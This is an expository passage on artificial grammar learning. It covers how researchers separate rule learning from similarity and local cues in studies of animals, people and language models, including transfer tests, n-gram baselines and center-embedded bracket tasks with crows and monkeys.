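The macaque experiments by Wilson's team show how large a bias can be. After hearing strings from an artificial grammar, the monkeys looked longer toward the source of the sound when a test string broke the rules, apparently because it surprised them. In the 2013 experiment, every grammatical test string shared a stretch of four to six sounds with at least one training string, while the ungrammatical ones shared stretches of only one or two sounds with any training string. A monkey that knew no rules could have reacted the same way if it noticed unfamiliar stretches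 of sound. Strings that broke a rule only at the very end would have helped to separate the two explanations, because they can share a long opening stretch with a training string and still be ungrammatical.

Beckers and colleagues found a bias in favor of the grammatical strings in all nine studies, which contained 11 relevant experiments. Some bias is expected because the same grammar produces the training strings and the grammatical test strings, so they tend to share long stretches unless the experimenter prevents it. Using four measures also gave Beckers and colleagues four chances to find a bias, and five of the 11 experiments showed one on only a single measure.

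The result means that similarity could explain what the animals did, but Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show similarity was the cause. They note that nobody had tested how far acoustic similarity influences responses in animal experiments of this kind, and that their measures may not match what an animal's brain computes. They could not test which measure best predicted the responses, because most of the studies had published only averages over several strings. Their criticism applies only to experiments with particular recorded sounds, not to studies where animals had to recognize a pattern in sounds they had never heard.

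These checks take much less work with software. Beckers and colleagues released their program, aglcheck, for free, and agldata's *Included studies* lists 11 experiments whose materials a researcher can examine, including Knowlton and Squire's. An experimenter can also use such measures before a study to search for a set of test strings in which the grammatical and ungrammatical halves have similar scores. If the search fails, it is useful to know that before training an animal for months.

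### N-gram baselines for language models

Researchers can check whether local patterns could account for a neural network's test score by training an n-gram model on the same data and giving it the same test. An n-gram model predicts each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it, using counts from the training data. For example, after training on ABCD, ABCE and BCDE, a trigram model that has just seen BC gives D a probability of 2/3 and E a probability of 1/3. If the network does no better than the n-gram model, its score is no evidence that it has learned more than local patterns.

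Which strings an n-gram baseline accepts depends on n. A bigram model accepts VRX, which the small grammar described earlier forbids, because every adjacent pair in it is legal. A trigram model that treats the start of a string as a symbol rejects it, since no training string opens with VR. In that grammar, the last two symbols always determine the automaton's state, as long as the start counts as a symbol. A trigram model that had seen every legal trigram would therefore accept exactly the grammatical strings, and no test string could distinguish it from a learner that knew the automaton. To show that a network has learned more than this, an experimenter needs a structure where the correct answer depends on symbols farther back than the baseline's context extends.

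For a language model trained on text from the internet, the equivalent check is to search the training corpus. A search can show whether a test item occurs there word for word, how often its parts occur, and how long a stretch it shares with any document. But exact matching misses a puzzle that appeared with different names, in different wording, or in another language. Any examples the experimenter puts in the prompt form a second training list, so the test items need to be balanced against both the corpus and these examples.

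When the training corpus is large, it is hard to know which test items are new to the model. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) and trains on 10 trillion of them. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, so the corpus is long enough for each pair to appear about 4,000 times on average, and an experimenter can't assume that the model has never seen an odd-looking pair. There are 125 trillion possible sequences of three tokens, so most of them can't have occurred, but the experimenter can only find out which ones by counting them in the corpus.

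People outside the company often can't count how much test items overlap with training items, because many developers don't publish their training data. Developers may also train models further on private examples or on text that other models wrote. Searching the public part of the data can show that an item was in training, but finding no match doesn't show that the item was new. Experimenters can instead train a small network from scratch on a list they control completely, which allows an exact count but supports conclusions only about that network. They can also keep the structure and express it in symbols that did not have that role in the model's training data, so that familiar fragments are of little use.

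## Replace the symbols to test for an abstract rule

A transfer test keeps the structure of the training strings and replaces the symbols. For example, a person who has memorized MTTV, VX and MVRX might have to judge BFFG, in which B stands for M, F for T and G for V. Every string in the new letters has a chunk strength of zero, because none of its letter pairs occurred in training. A learner who can still tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones must be doing more than recognizing familiar fragments. But a learner who has stored only fragments can also pass the test, although many psychologists took success on it as the best evidence that people learn abstract rules.

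### Changed letters

In an early experiment of this kind, Arthur Reber (1969) found that people who had practiced on strings from a grammar could memorize further strings from it more easily, even when he changed the letters. He concluded that they had learned an abstract structure that could be applied to any set of symbols. Most later experiments instead asked people to judge whether strings in new letters were grammatical. Even Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, acknowledged that transfer tests may reveal some genuine abstraction.

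Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, were more skeptical. People typically sorted 55% to 60% of strings correctly after the letters changed, but some untrained groups score as well, and few experiments had included an untrained group. Redington and Chater still thought the effect was probably real, because a few better controlled experiments had found it. In St. John and Shanks's experiment, for example, people scored 59% with new letters and a control group scored 51%. Redington and Chater's main objection was that even a real effect would not show that people had stored anything abstract.

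### How stored fragments can transfer

Redington and Chater wrote a set of very simple models, one of which stores every letter pair from the training strings. Given a string in new letters, it looks for a way to translate each new letter into a different old one so that all the resulting pairs are among those it stored. It accepts the string if it finds one.

Suppose the model has stored only the letter pairs VX and XV from training. It accepts BFBF, because replacing B with V and F with X gives VXVX, which contains only stored pairs. It rejects BFFB, because FF would become VV or XX, and it has stored neither. The model has responded to an abstract pattern of repetition, but the abstraction happened during the test, when it matched the new letters to the stored pairs.

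A model that stores only pairs of adjacent letters often permits too many translations. If trained on MTTV, VX and MVRX, it would accept BBFG, because BBFG can be translated into TTVX, and TT, TV and VX all appeared in training. But the grammar never allows a string to open with a double letter. A model that also stores the first letter of each training string would reject BBFG, since T is the only letter that doubled in training and it never came first.

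Redington and Chater tried their models on the materials of several published experiments. The table gives percentages of correct answers for four of them.

| Experiment | People, same letters or symbols | People, new ones | Model with pairs, new ones | Model with trigrams, starts and ends, new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Vokey | 60 | 56 | 50 | 67 |
| Whittlesea and Dorken | 59 | 53 | 50 | 67 |
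| St. John and Shanks | 60 | 59 | 50 | 72 |
| Altmann, Dienes and Goode (fourth experiment) | 71 | 65 | 52 | 59 |

The trigram model did better than people in the first three experiments. In the last experiment, people did better than all 15 models that Redington and Chater tried. But people had an advantage because each new symbol stood for the same old one throughout the test, so they could work out the translation gradually, while the models started again with each string.

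Working out which new letter replaces which old one can be surprisingly easy. In the materials that many of these experiments shared, training strings open with MS, MV or VX. Suppose the first three test strings are JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ, all with legal openings. Two different letters follow an opening J, so J must be M. B can follow J and can also open a string, so B is V. F follows an opening B, so F is X. D must then be S, which leaves R for H. A person who remembers the three opening pairs can therefore translate the rest of the test.

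An experimenter can prevent this by changing the letters for every string, as Whittlesea and Dorken did. Then only the pattern of repeated letters carries over, which may not be enough to identify the grammar. In the small grammar described earlier, MTV is legal and VRX is not. Both consist of three different letters, so either could appear as BFG, and even a person who knew the whole automaton would have to guess whether BFG stood for a legal string.

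Abstraction at test is enough to show that a learner can recognize an old pattern in new symbols, but not that training left an abstract rule in memory. For the second claim, Redington and Chater recommend tests that give people no reason to start looking for rules, such as asking which strings they have seen before. Reber's 1969 memorization measure came closer to this than sorting does. Models that only accept or reject finished strings don't explain why memorizing became easier.

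### Infants and the pattern ABA

Gary Marcus and colleagues adapted the transfer test for seven-month-old infants in 1999. As Petkov and ten Cate describe, each infant heard many strings of syllables with one pattern, either ABA, as in "ga ti ga", or ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The experimenters then played strings made of new syllables. The infants responded differently depending on whether the new strings followed the familiar pattern, which suggested they had learned something that did not depend on particular syllables.

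Critics replied that the infants may only have noticed repetition. ABB contains an immediate repeat and ABA does not, and infants, like adults, tend to rely on this cue. A learner that registers only whether each syllable matches the one before would register "ga ti ga" as different-different and "ga ti ti" as different-same. A neural network that had already learned to detect sameness could separate the two patterns this way, without a rule about the whole string.

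Detecting sameness is somewhat abstract, since it works for any syllable, but it is a much narrower ability than learning whatever rule an experimenter chooses. No transfer test with entirely new syllables can remove sameness as a cue, because all that remains of the pattern is which positions match. The test can only make the comparisons harder. To tell AAB from ABB, the infant would have to notice where the repeat comes, because both contain one. ABCA and ABCB have no immediate repeat, so the infant would have to compare syllables that are farther apart.

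### Budgerigars and zebra finches

In a similar test in 2016, Spierings and ten Cate trained zebra finches and budgerigars to tell XYX from XXY in strings of sounds, then rearranged the familiar sounds into new strings. According to ten Cate, the zebra finches judged the new strings by the positions each sound had occupied in training, while the budgerigars judged them by their structure. Watanabe and Tsuji add that the budgerigars at first failed with entirely new sounds. After further training with eight sounds instead of six, five of the six budgerigars could distinguish the patterns in four new sounds the first time they heard them.

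Ghirlanda and colleagues had argued that their trace memory model could explain this study. Watanabe and Tsuji object that the analysis covered only the test with rearranged sounds. The later test with new sounds is harder for the model to explain, because a bird that keeps only a separate memory of each training sound has nothing to compare a new sound with. The objection about repetition still applies, however, because the budgerigars may have listened only for the immediate repeat in XXY, which XYX lacks.

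New symbols must also sound or look unlike the old ones. Moving tones to different frequencies may not be enough, because a sequence that goes low, high, low keeps that shape at any pitch. Rats in an experiment by Murphy's team still distinguished tone patterns after such a change, but Petkov and ten Cate note that researchers disagree about whether the rats had learned a general pattern or still heard a similarity between the old and new tones.

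Watanabe and Tsuji's picture experiment, mentioned earlier, followed the same design. Only one of its four birds reached the final test with new pictures. It usually chose correctly for six pairs of sequences and got the other six the wrong way around. Its choices depended on the position of the new picture, K. The bird chose the XYX key about 86% of the time when K came second, but only 23% when K came last. This habit gives the right answer for IKI and IIK but the wrong one for KIK and KKI. By contrast, eight of ten students learned the original task, in an average of 28.5 trials, and then judged all 24 new sequences correctly. Budgerigars may therefore be able to transfer such patterns only in sound, but the experiment had too few birds to settle the question.

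### Telling language models a new rule

Experimenters can give a language model unfamiliar symbols by inventing a language. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues did this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) to test the claim that such models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, all older models by 2026, and ran Qwen 3 both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Each model and setting received the rules of a language in plain English, with no example answers, and produced 50 outputs for each task.

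One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. Models might produce these pairs just by repeating whatever appears in the prompt, so the experimenters gave the same list of pairs two roles. When they told GPT-4o to ignore the list and write an ordinary story, the rare pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical story. When they told it to write in a language built from the list, the share was 57%. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, did not reliably distinguish the two roles.

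Another group asked for a second, irrelevant verb beside each main verb. When the instructions also said the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, the verbs became less similar in all five sets of outputs. Familiar word combinations do not easily explain this, because verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings.

The translation tasks were the most demanding, with about 15 rules in one and 17 in the other. In the first, the ending -qw marks the past in one language and the future in the other, so copying the ending gives the wrong tense. On this task, all the models' answers were closer to the correct answer than random strings were. The second task also replaced ordinary letters, spaces and punctuation with unfamiliar symbols. The typical similarity to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o,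 and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the models could have copied their answers. They searched eight public training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated texts. They then used n-gram counts from these corpora to predict how the translations should continue. The top prediction was part of the correct answer for only one of 12 versions of the prompts. These checks make direct copying unlikely, but they are weaker evidence for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its training data.

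A model that applied only two or three of the 15 rules might also beat random strings, so Qwen's occasional perfect translations are stronger evidence. To produce them, Qwen had to combine many rules correctly in symbols that rarely play those roles. But the models had received the rules in words, so their success shows that some models can apply a new rule and leaves open whether they could have inferred it from examples, as people in Reber's experiments had to.

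### Small models and new nouns

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) reached a more negative conclusion with small models trained from scratch. The study concerned a pattern children learn about nouns, that things with the same name generally have the same shape. A child who knows that balls are round and blocks are square may learn this pattern, and can then apply it to a new name after one example.

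Cacioli built training texts from invented words, in sentences like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi", "zeppo" and "frell" stand for a shape, a color and a texture. Each noun always went with the same shape word, while the color and texture words varied. After training, the models always chose the right shape word over a wrong one for familiar nouns, but for new nouns they chose the designated shape word only 51% to 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

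This result cannot show that the models lacked the general rule. They had never seen the new nouns with any shape word, so even a learner that knew each noun goes with one shape would have had to guess.

A follow-up was fairer because it first gave the model one example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". The average rank of the correct word, *sallo*, among the possible shape words then improved from 5.7 to 4.3. But it improved about as much when the question was about a different new noun, so the model had apparently just become more likely to repeat a recent shape word. This test was still flawed because the new nouns had played no part in training. Cacioli found that the model represented them all almost identically, so it could hardly assign a shape to one in particular. A better design would first introduce the new nouns in sentences that reveal nothing about shape, then give the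 example.

Cacioli's feature-swap check is more informative. In one training text, one group of nouns went with constant shapes and a second group went with constant textures. When the wording of the test sentence indicated which group a noun belonged to, the models answered 98% to 100% of the questions about the second group correctly. When they had only the noun to go by, they scored 14% to 24%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They had evidently not learned which kind of feature each noun went with. They may have relied on the wording of the sentence or chosen a shape word by default, and Cacioli notes that the result fits both explanations.

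### Why the two studies disagree

The conclusions differ partly because the studies tested different abilities. Zimmerman and colleagues told the models each rule and counted any clear movement toward it as success. Cacioli required the models to discover a regularity across many nouns and extend it to a new one. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

The models also differed in size. The Llama model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 2,700 times as many as Cacioli's largest. Cacioli found no improvement with size, but the largest model was only about seven times the size of the smallest. Size alone also doesn't explain success on Zimmerman and colleagues' tasks, since Llama did worst on most of them.

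Training may matter more. Cacioli's models were trained on a few repeated sentence types, and memorizing those types was enough to predict most words. Large language models are trained on huge amounts of varied text, including definitions, puzzles and descriptions of languages, and most are then trained further to follow instructions. Cacioli cites a 2023 study by Lake and Baroni, who trained a network on many different small grammars and found that it could combine familiar parts in new ways. Cacioli's result is therefore evidence about small models trained on repetitive text and doesn't establish a general limit on learning from word sequences.

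### Asking for the rule

Asking a learner for the rule along with the answer is another way to find out what it is using. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tried this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles cover simple concepts such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". They are based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of abstract reasoning.

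In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the main condition, the models received the grids as digits, one for each color. The researchers compared each stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers had intended. A rule could match the intended one, fit all the examples in an unintended way, or fail to fit them.

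With numbers as input and access to programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people had solved in an earlier study. But about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for their correct answers. People had also seen colors rather than numbers, so digits could not have misled them.

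One puzzle asks for the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them by size and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. On a row coded 2, 5, 8, both the intended rule and Claude's rule give 5. Changing the first color to 9 makes the row 9, 5, 8, so the intended answer is still 5, but Claude's rule gives 8. Replacing the symbols therefore exposes the unintended rule, here without querying the model.

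Accuracy can also understate what a model has understood. When o3 was given the puzzles as images and could use programming tools, it often found the intended rule but failed to apply it. It stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for 29%.

A stated rule is still indirect evidence. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their rules in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the rules were not arbitrary. But a learner can work out a rule after finding the answer, and Redington and Chater had warned that people might do this when asked to explain themselves. A missing rule doesn't prove much either, since people who sort letter strings well often can't say how. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so one answer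 is a poor guide to how a model usually solves a puzzle.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind, generated partly because models might have seen the originals in training. Each puzzle has ten test grids, which gives an unintended rule more chances to fail. The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the individual grids correctly, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

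That stricter score cannot distinguish a wrong rule from a right one applied incorrectly. Mondorf and colleagues scored the grids but not the rules used to produce them, so their results don't show whether unintended rules have become less common since o3. They also tested only open-weight models, which leaves out the strongest models of 2026.

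## Test for nested structure: monkeys, birds and people

Much of the dispute over abstract rules has been about center-embedding, which places matched pairs inside one another, like the brackets in ( [ ] ). English does this in "The dog the girl fed barked", where "the girl fed" sits inside "the dog barked". In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another of the same kind, is the core of human language and that no other species has it. Fitch and Hauser then tested monkeys on AⁿBⁿ, a grammar that lengthens a string by adding each new AB pair in the middle. A finite automaton can't recognize this grammar unless n has a limit.

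### Tamarins and starlings

In Fitch and Hauser's 2004 experiment, human adults and cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, listened to strings of spoken syllables. According to Petkov and ten Cate, male and female speakers produced the two categories of syllable, A and B. One grammar, (AB)ⁿ, generated ABAB and ABABAB, and the other generated AABB and AAABBB. People noticed strings that broke either grammar, but the tamarins noticed only strings that broke (AB)ⁿ, the grammar a finite automaton can handle. Harvard Gazette's *Monkeys unable to master grammar crucial to language* (2004) reported that nonhuman primates cannot grasp a component of grammar that every human language uses.

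Two years later, songbirds appeared to succeed where the monkeys had failed. In *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006) trained 11 European starlings to respond to one type of string and not to the other. Training used eight AABB strings and eight ABAB strings, where the As were eight rattles and the Bs eight warbles, all from one male's song. Both types were made of the same sounds, so they differed only in order. Nine birds learned the task, taking between 9,400 and 56,200 trials. The first four to reach a steady level of performance went on to further tests.

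Gentner and colleagues measured accuracy with d′, which is 0 when a bird responds equally often to both types. For a bird with no general tendency to respond or hold back, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers and a d′ of 2 to about 84%. The four birds averaged 2.52 on the training strings and 1.08 in their first 100 trials with 16 new strings, so they had learned more than the individual training strings. They also averaged 1.37 on strings of six sounds and 1.27 on strings of eight, although they had trained only on strings of four.

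A bird could still have done all this with a shortcut. The table shows which strings a bird would treat like AABB under each of six strategies.

| Strategy | AABB | ABAB | AAAB | ABBB | ABBA | BAAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some As, then equally many Bs | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Opens with AA | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Ends with BB | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Contains AA anywhere | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
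| Never has A straight after B | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Changes from A to B exactly once | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All six strategies separate AABB from ABAB, so the training strings give no reason to prefer one over another. The starlings also heard the four violations in the table, along with AAAA, BBBB, AABBB and AAABB. All four birds responded differently to strings with equal and unequal runs. On average, their responses to the violations didn't match the shortcuts' predictions. Gentner and colleagues concluded that the birds had learned AⁿBⁿ or an equivalent rule.

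As in the finch experiment, averages could hide birds that used different shortcuts. According to ten Cate, the experimenters did not examine how each bird told the strings apart or test the birds with new kinds of sound. Responses also differed among the four unequal patterns, whereas a bird that knew the exact rule might reject all four about equally.

In 2009, three years before the finch study described earlier, van Heijningen's team checked both points in a similar experiment with zebra finches. The finches could tell the two types of string apart, but ten Cate reports that they relied on local cues, such as the presence of AA, and that these cues varied from bird to bird. Only one finch still separated the patterns when the experimenters switched to new kinds of sound. In later experiments with strings of pictures, the keas all attended to whether an A came straight after a B, while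 the pigeons, like the finches, used different cues from one another.

### Counting instead of nesting

A bird could follow the top row of the table perfectly without having learned anything about nesting. Ojima and Okanoya (2014), in *The Non-Hierarchical Nature of the Chomsky Hierarchy-Driven Artificial-Grammar Learning*, credit this objection to Michael Corballis and to Perruchet and Rey. The grammar builds AABB by putting one AB pair inside another, but nothing in the finished string connects a particular A with a particular B. A listener can count the As and then the Bs, or compare how long the two runs last.

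These methods accept exactly the same strings as the nesting rule, so no string of As and Bs can distinguish a learner that nests from one that counts. A finite automaton cannot count without limit, but it can count to four, and no string in the starling experiment had more than four As.

People probably did not nest the syllables either. Perruchet and Rey (2005) repeated the experiment with adults in *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?* They got the same result as Fitch and Hauser, but showed that the adults had learned the strings without using the nested structure. When they changed the procedure so that people had to use that structure, they found no evidence of learning. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) cites a human study with the same syllables in which accuracy rose with string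 length. Nesting should get harder with length, so those listeners were probably noticing when the voice changed.

The difference between people and tamarins may therefore have had little to do with nested structure. The experiment could not have shown that either species can learn it.

### Matching each A with its own B

Corballis, and Perruchet and Rey, proposed repairing the test by giving each A its own partner B. In the string A1 A2 B2 B1, B1 must close the pair that A1 opened. A string such as A1 A2 A3 B3 B1 B2 then breaks the grammar even though it has three As followed by three Bs. Counting is no longer enough, because the learner has to know which B belongs with which A and where each B goes.

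This version is much harder. Ojima and Okanoya compared 18 experiments on human adults and found that people learned the grammar only under particular conditions. In experiments with visual strings, they usually had to search for rules, get feedback on their guesses and study 200 to 300 strings. It also helped if partners had some natural link, such as similar consonants or related words. In one experiment without such a link, a quarter of the adults failed to learn the pairs after 400 strings.

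The order of training matters too. Lai and Poletiek found that people succeeded if they first saw simple pairs, then one pair inside another, and then three levels of pairs, but failed if they saw the same kinds of string in random order. People can also learn without looking for rules, but in the one experiment that showed this, they typed 900 strings over two weeks.

Matched pairs do not remove every surface cue. In a 2008 experiment by de Vries's team, people detected violations that contained a repeated element but missed violations without one. The people who succeeded may have noticed only the repeats.

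In 2011 Abe and Watanabe made the more surprising claim that Bengalese finches learn matched pairs nested three deep just by listening for 60 minutes, without feedback. No sound resembled its partner. Ojima and Okanoya point out that nobody had shown that people could learn so much from sounds in any amount of time. In 2012 Beckers's team examined the test strings and found that acoustic similarity could also explain the result, as it could in the nine studies discussed earlier.

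### Baboons that nested without examples

*Centre-embedded structures are a by-product of associative learning and working memory constraints* (Rey, Perruchet and Fagot, 2012) reports an experiment in which baboons never saw a nested sequence. Each baboon learned pairs of shapes on a touchscreen, such as touching B1 after A1 and B2 after A2. In the test, it had to touch A1 and then A2, after which B1 and B2 appeared together and it could touch them in either order. A baboon with no preference would choose B2 first half the time. The baboons chose B2 first more often than B1, which produced the nested order A1 A2 B2 B1.

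Memory can explain this order without a rule about nesting. A2 was the most recent shape, so the baboon remembered it more strongly than A1 and recalled B2 first, which left only B1. Rey and colleagues suggest that nesting in human language might also have developed from associations and the limits of working memory. *What baboons can (not) tell us about natural language grammars* (2016) accepts their explanation of the baboons' behavior but questions how much it can teach us about human grammar. Ojima and Okanoya add that nobody had given people the same test, so it was unknown whether people share the baboons' preference.

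### Brackets for monkeys and children

In 2020, Stephen Ferrigno's team used brackets, whose shapes show which ones belong together. Four brackets appeared in random places on a screen or on cards, and participants learned to touch them in a nested order, such as { ( ) } or { [ ] }, according to Science News' *Monkeys may share a key grammar-related skill with humans*. The test then combined ( ) with [ ], which had never appeared together.

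Four brackets have 24 possible orders, and two of these, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], are nested, so random touching would produce a nested order 8.3% of the time. A learner who knows only that both opening brackets come before both closing ones would choose among four orders. Two are nested and two are crossed, like ( [ ) ], so this learner would nest half the time. Comparing nested with crossed orders is therefore more informative than comparing the rate of nested orders with 8.3%.

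Adults, including Americans and members of the Tsimane' people of the Bolivian Amazon, produced nested orders in 60% to 90% of trials, according to Live Science's *Crows outthink monkeys, can grasp recursive patterns*. Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human* reports about 40% for children aged three to four. The rhesus monkeys at first nested and crossed the brackets about equally often, which is consistent with their knowing only that opening brackets come first. After more training, two of the three monkeys nested more often than they crossed, and one of those two nested in about half its trials.

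### Two crows

Liao and colleagues gave two carrion crows the same task. The crows trained on { ( ) } and { [ ] } until they were right more than 70% of the time for two days. Test trials with ( ) and [ ] then made up a tenth of each session. In these trials the crows got food for any order, so they couldn't learn the answer during the test.

Across 212 test trials, the crows produced 80 nested orders (38%), 38 crossed orders (18%) and 17 orders that completed one pair before starting the other (8%). The remaining responses fit none of these patterns. Random pecking would produce nested orders in about 8.3% of trials. Liao and colleagues concluded that crows can produce nested orders, and do so after less training than the monkeys needed.

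Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot replied in 2023 that ordinary associative learning could produce the same result. Every closing bracket had a border, and in training the last two symbols always had borders while the first two never did. Lind and Jon-And retell the argument, and the table applies it to a crow that starts with the round bracket.

| Peck | Symbols not yet pecked | What training taught | Choice |
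|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( , [ , ) , ] | Symbols with borders never come first | ( |
| 2 | [ , ) , ] | Symbols with borders never come second | [ |
| 3 | ) , ] | After [ in second place comes ] | ] |
| 4 | ) | No symbol comes twice | ) |

The result is ( [ ] ). A crow that starts with the square bracket produces [ ] in the same way. It never needs to know that one pair surrounds another.

The explanation requires the crow to prioritize its habits differently at different moments. After pecking (, the crow should already tend to peck ) second because of the link between them, which would complete that pair before it started [ ]. Its avoidance of borders must override the link at that point, but the link must then guide the third peck, when both remaining symbols have borders. This is plausible, because pecking a bordered symbol second had always been an error in training. The crows completed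 one pair before starting the other no more often than chance would predict.

### The reply with three pairs

Rey had already raised the issue of the borders in 2022, when the crow study appeared. Liao told Scientific American that a crow that knew only to leave bordered symbols until last would cross the brackets as often as it nested them. That counters an explanation based on borders alone, but the learned link at the third peck makes nesting more likely.

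The crow study contains a better reply. Critics of the monkey experiment had suggested that the animals combined positions with links, so Liao and colleagues also trained the crows on sequences of three pairs. The two training sequences had the form A1 A2 A3 B3 B2 B1 and A4 A5 A6 B6 B5 B4. Some tests replaced a pair with the pair from the same level of the other sequence. The crows produced nested sequences in 313 of 482 of these trials (65%), but they could have done so by keeping every bracket in its trained position.

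Other tests put two pairs from the same level together, such as the outer pairs 1 and 4 with the middle pair 5. In training, the two brackets of an outer pair had never come one after the other, so the crows had not learned a link from A1 to B1 or from A4 to B4. They may have learned a link from A5 to B5, because pair 5 had been the inner pair in some of the earlier two-pair training. The crows produced a nested order in 266 of 863 such trials (31%). Only six of the 720 possible orders of six brackets are nested, so random pecking would succeed less than 1% of the time. Liao and colleagues call this compelling evidence of a recursive strategy.

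Random pecking is too weak a baseline, however. A crow could instead keep each bracket as close as possible to its trained position. With pairs 1, 4 and 5, it would peck A1 and A4 in either order, then A5, then B5, then B1 and B4 in either order. Half of the resulting sequences are nested, and the proportion is the same for every kind of mixed trial. A crow with no notion of nesting could therefore score higher than 31%.

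It would also almost never produce the fully crossed order A1 A4 A5 B1 B4 B5, so the rarity of that response is not evidence against it. Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on positions did not explain the crows' data. A more direct check would be to take only the trials that began A4 A1 A5 B5 and measure how often the crow then chose B1 before B4. A crow relying on positions alone would do so half the time, while one using nesting would do so nearly always. Learned links would favor choosing B4 first, which is incorrect, because B4 came right after B5 in training.

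### A test item that would decide

On an even better item, the rival explanation would predict a specific mistake. Such an item could be built from the materials of the crows' second experiment. The crows were trained on < [ ] > and [ { } ], then tested on < > with { }. They produced a nested order in 73% of trials, almost always < { } >. But this order also keeps every bracket in its trained position, so it does not show that the crows were nesting the pairs.

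The experimenter could instead control the first two pecks by showing ( and then <, as Rey and colleagues did with the baboons, and then let the crow choose between the closing brackets. A crow that nests should complete the sequence as ( < > ), while one that follows trained positions should peck ), which came third in training, and produce the crossed order ( < ) >. The borders cannot help the crow choose, because both remaining brackets have one. Learned links do not favor the nested answer either, because [ always followed < in training, and ) always followed (.

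A nested answer would count against Rey and Fagot's explanation, but a crow could still be choosing the partner of whichever bracket it remembers best, as the baboons did. If the crow remembers each new opening bracket better than the one before, this habit closes brackets in nested order at any depth its memory can support. It is then hard to say what a rule for nesting would add without asking how the animal stores and retrieves the sequence.

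The crows were also trained on six brackets before they were tested on six, so their success does not show that they could extend nesting from two pairs to three. Liao and colleagues chose not to test this because they doubted that an animal would know how to respond, and because even children struggle to generalize to greater depth. Ferrigno's 2018 dissertation gives some evidence of this ability in one monkey, which partly extended what it had learned from four items to six.

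### Adults and greater depth

*Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey, 2025) tested whether adults could extend nesting, and what kind of memory they used. The study recruited 100 people online and showed them pairs of matching shapes, one blue and one red. Everyone had to click the blue shapes first. Half then had to click the matching red shapes in reverse order, which is nested, and the other half in the same order as the blue ones, which is cross-serial.

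Participants learned two sequences of four items by trial and error. They later saw new shapes in sets of four, six and eight. They got no feedback on mistakes in the first five trials with each set, and then trained on that set. The table shows the percentage of fully correct sequences in those first five trials and the score someone would get by knowing only to click blue before red.

| Items | Nested | Cross-serial | Blue first, otherwise guessing |
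|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79 | 86 | 50 |
| 6 | 44 | 76 | 17 |
| 8 | 55 | 72 | 4 |

Many people in the nested group had evidently learned something that worked at a depth they had never practiced, but others had not. A person can succeed with four items by remembering the pattern "first shape, second shape, second shape, first shape", which a finite automaton can handle and which doesn't specify an order for six. Some people seem to have fallen back on an easier idea, because 16% of the nested group's six-item responses were in cross-serial order. The cross-serial group made the opposite mistake in less than 1% of its responses.

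The scores changed little between six and eight items, even though no one had practiced with eight. Ferrigno and colleagues infer that training with six items had taught people a rule that extends to new lengths. A rule that stops at four pairs would fit the data equally well, but they think people are unlikely to learn such a limit before seeing four pairs.

### A stack or a queue

The cross-serial group's advantage is surprising under the theory of formal grammars that Chomsky and others developed in the 1950s, which ranks cross-serial order as more complex than nesting because of the memory it requires. Nesting needs only one stack, a memory that returns the last item first. If a person stores the blue shapes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a stack, the shapes come back as 4, 3, 2 and 1, which is the nested order. Cross-serial order needs a second stack to reverse them again.

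A queue returns the first item first, so it gives cross-serial order directly. To produce nested order, a person has to go through the whole list to find the last item, then start again from the front to find the one before it, and so on. If people store sequences in a queue, they should therefore find nesting harder, and they did. Similarly, in a 1986 study by Bach's team, Dutch speakers understood cross-serial verb clusters more easily than German speakers understood nested clusters with the same meaning.

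The greater difficulty of nesting does not rule out that people use a stack for nesting and a queue for cross-serial order, because stacks might be harder to use. The time between clicks provides a separate test. The table shows how many steps it takes to find each red shape when there are four pairs, counting each item read or moved as one step.

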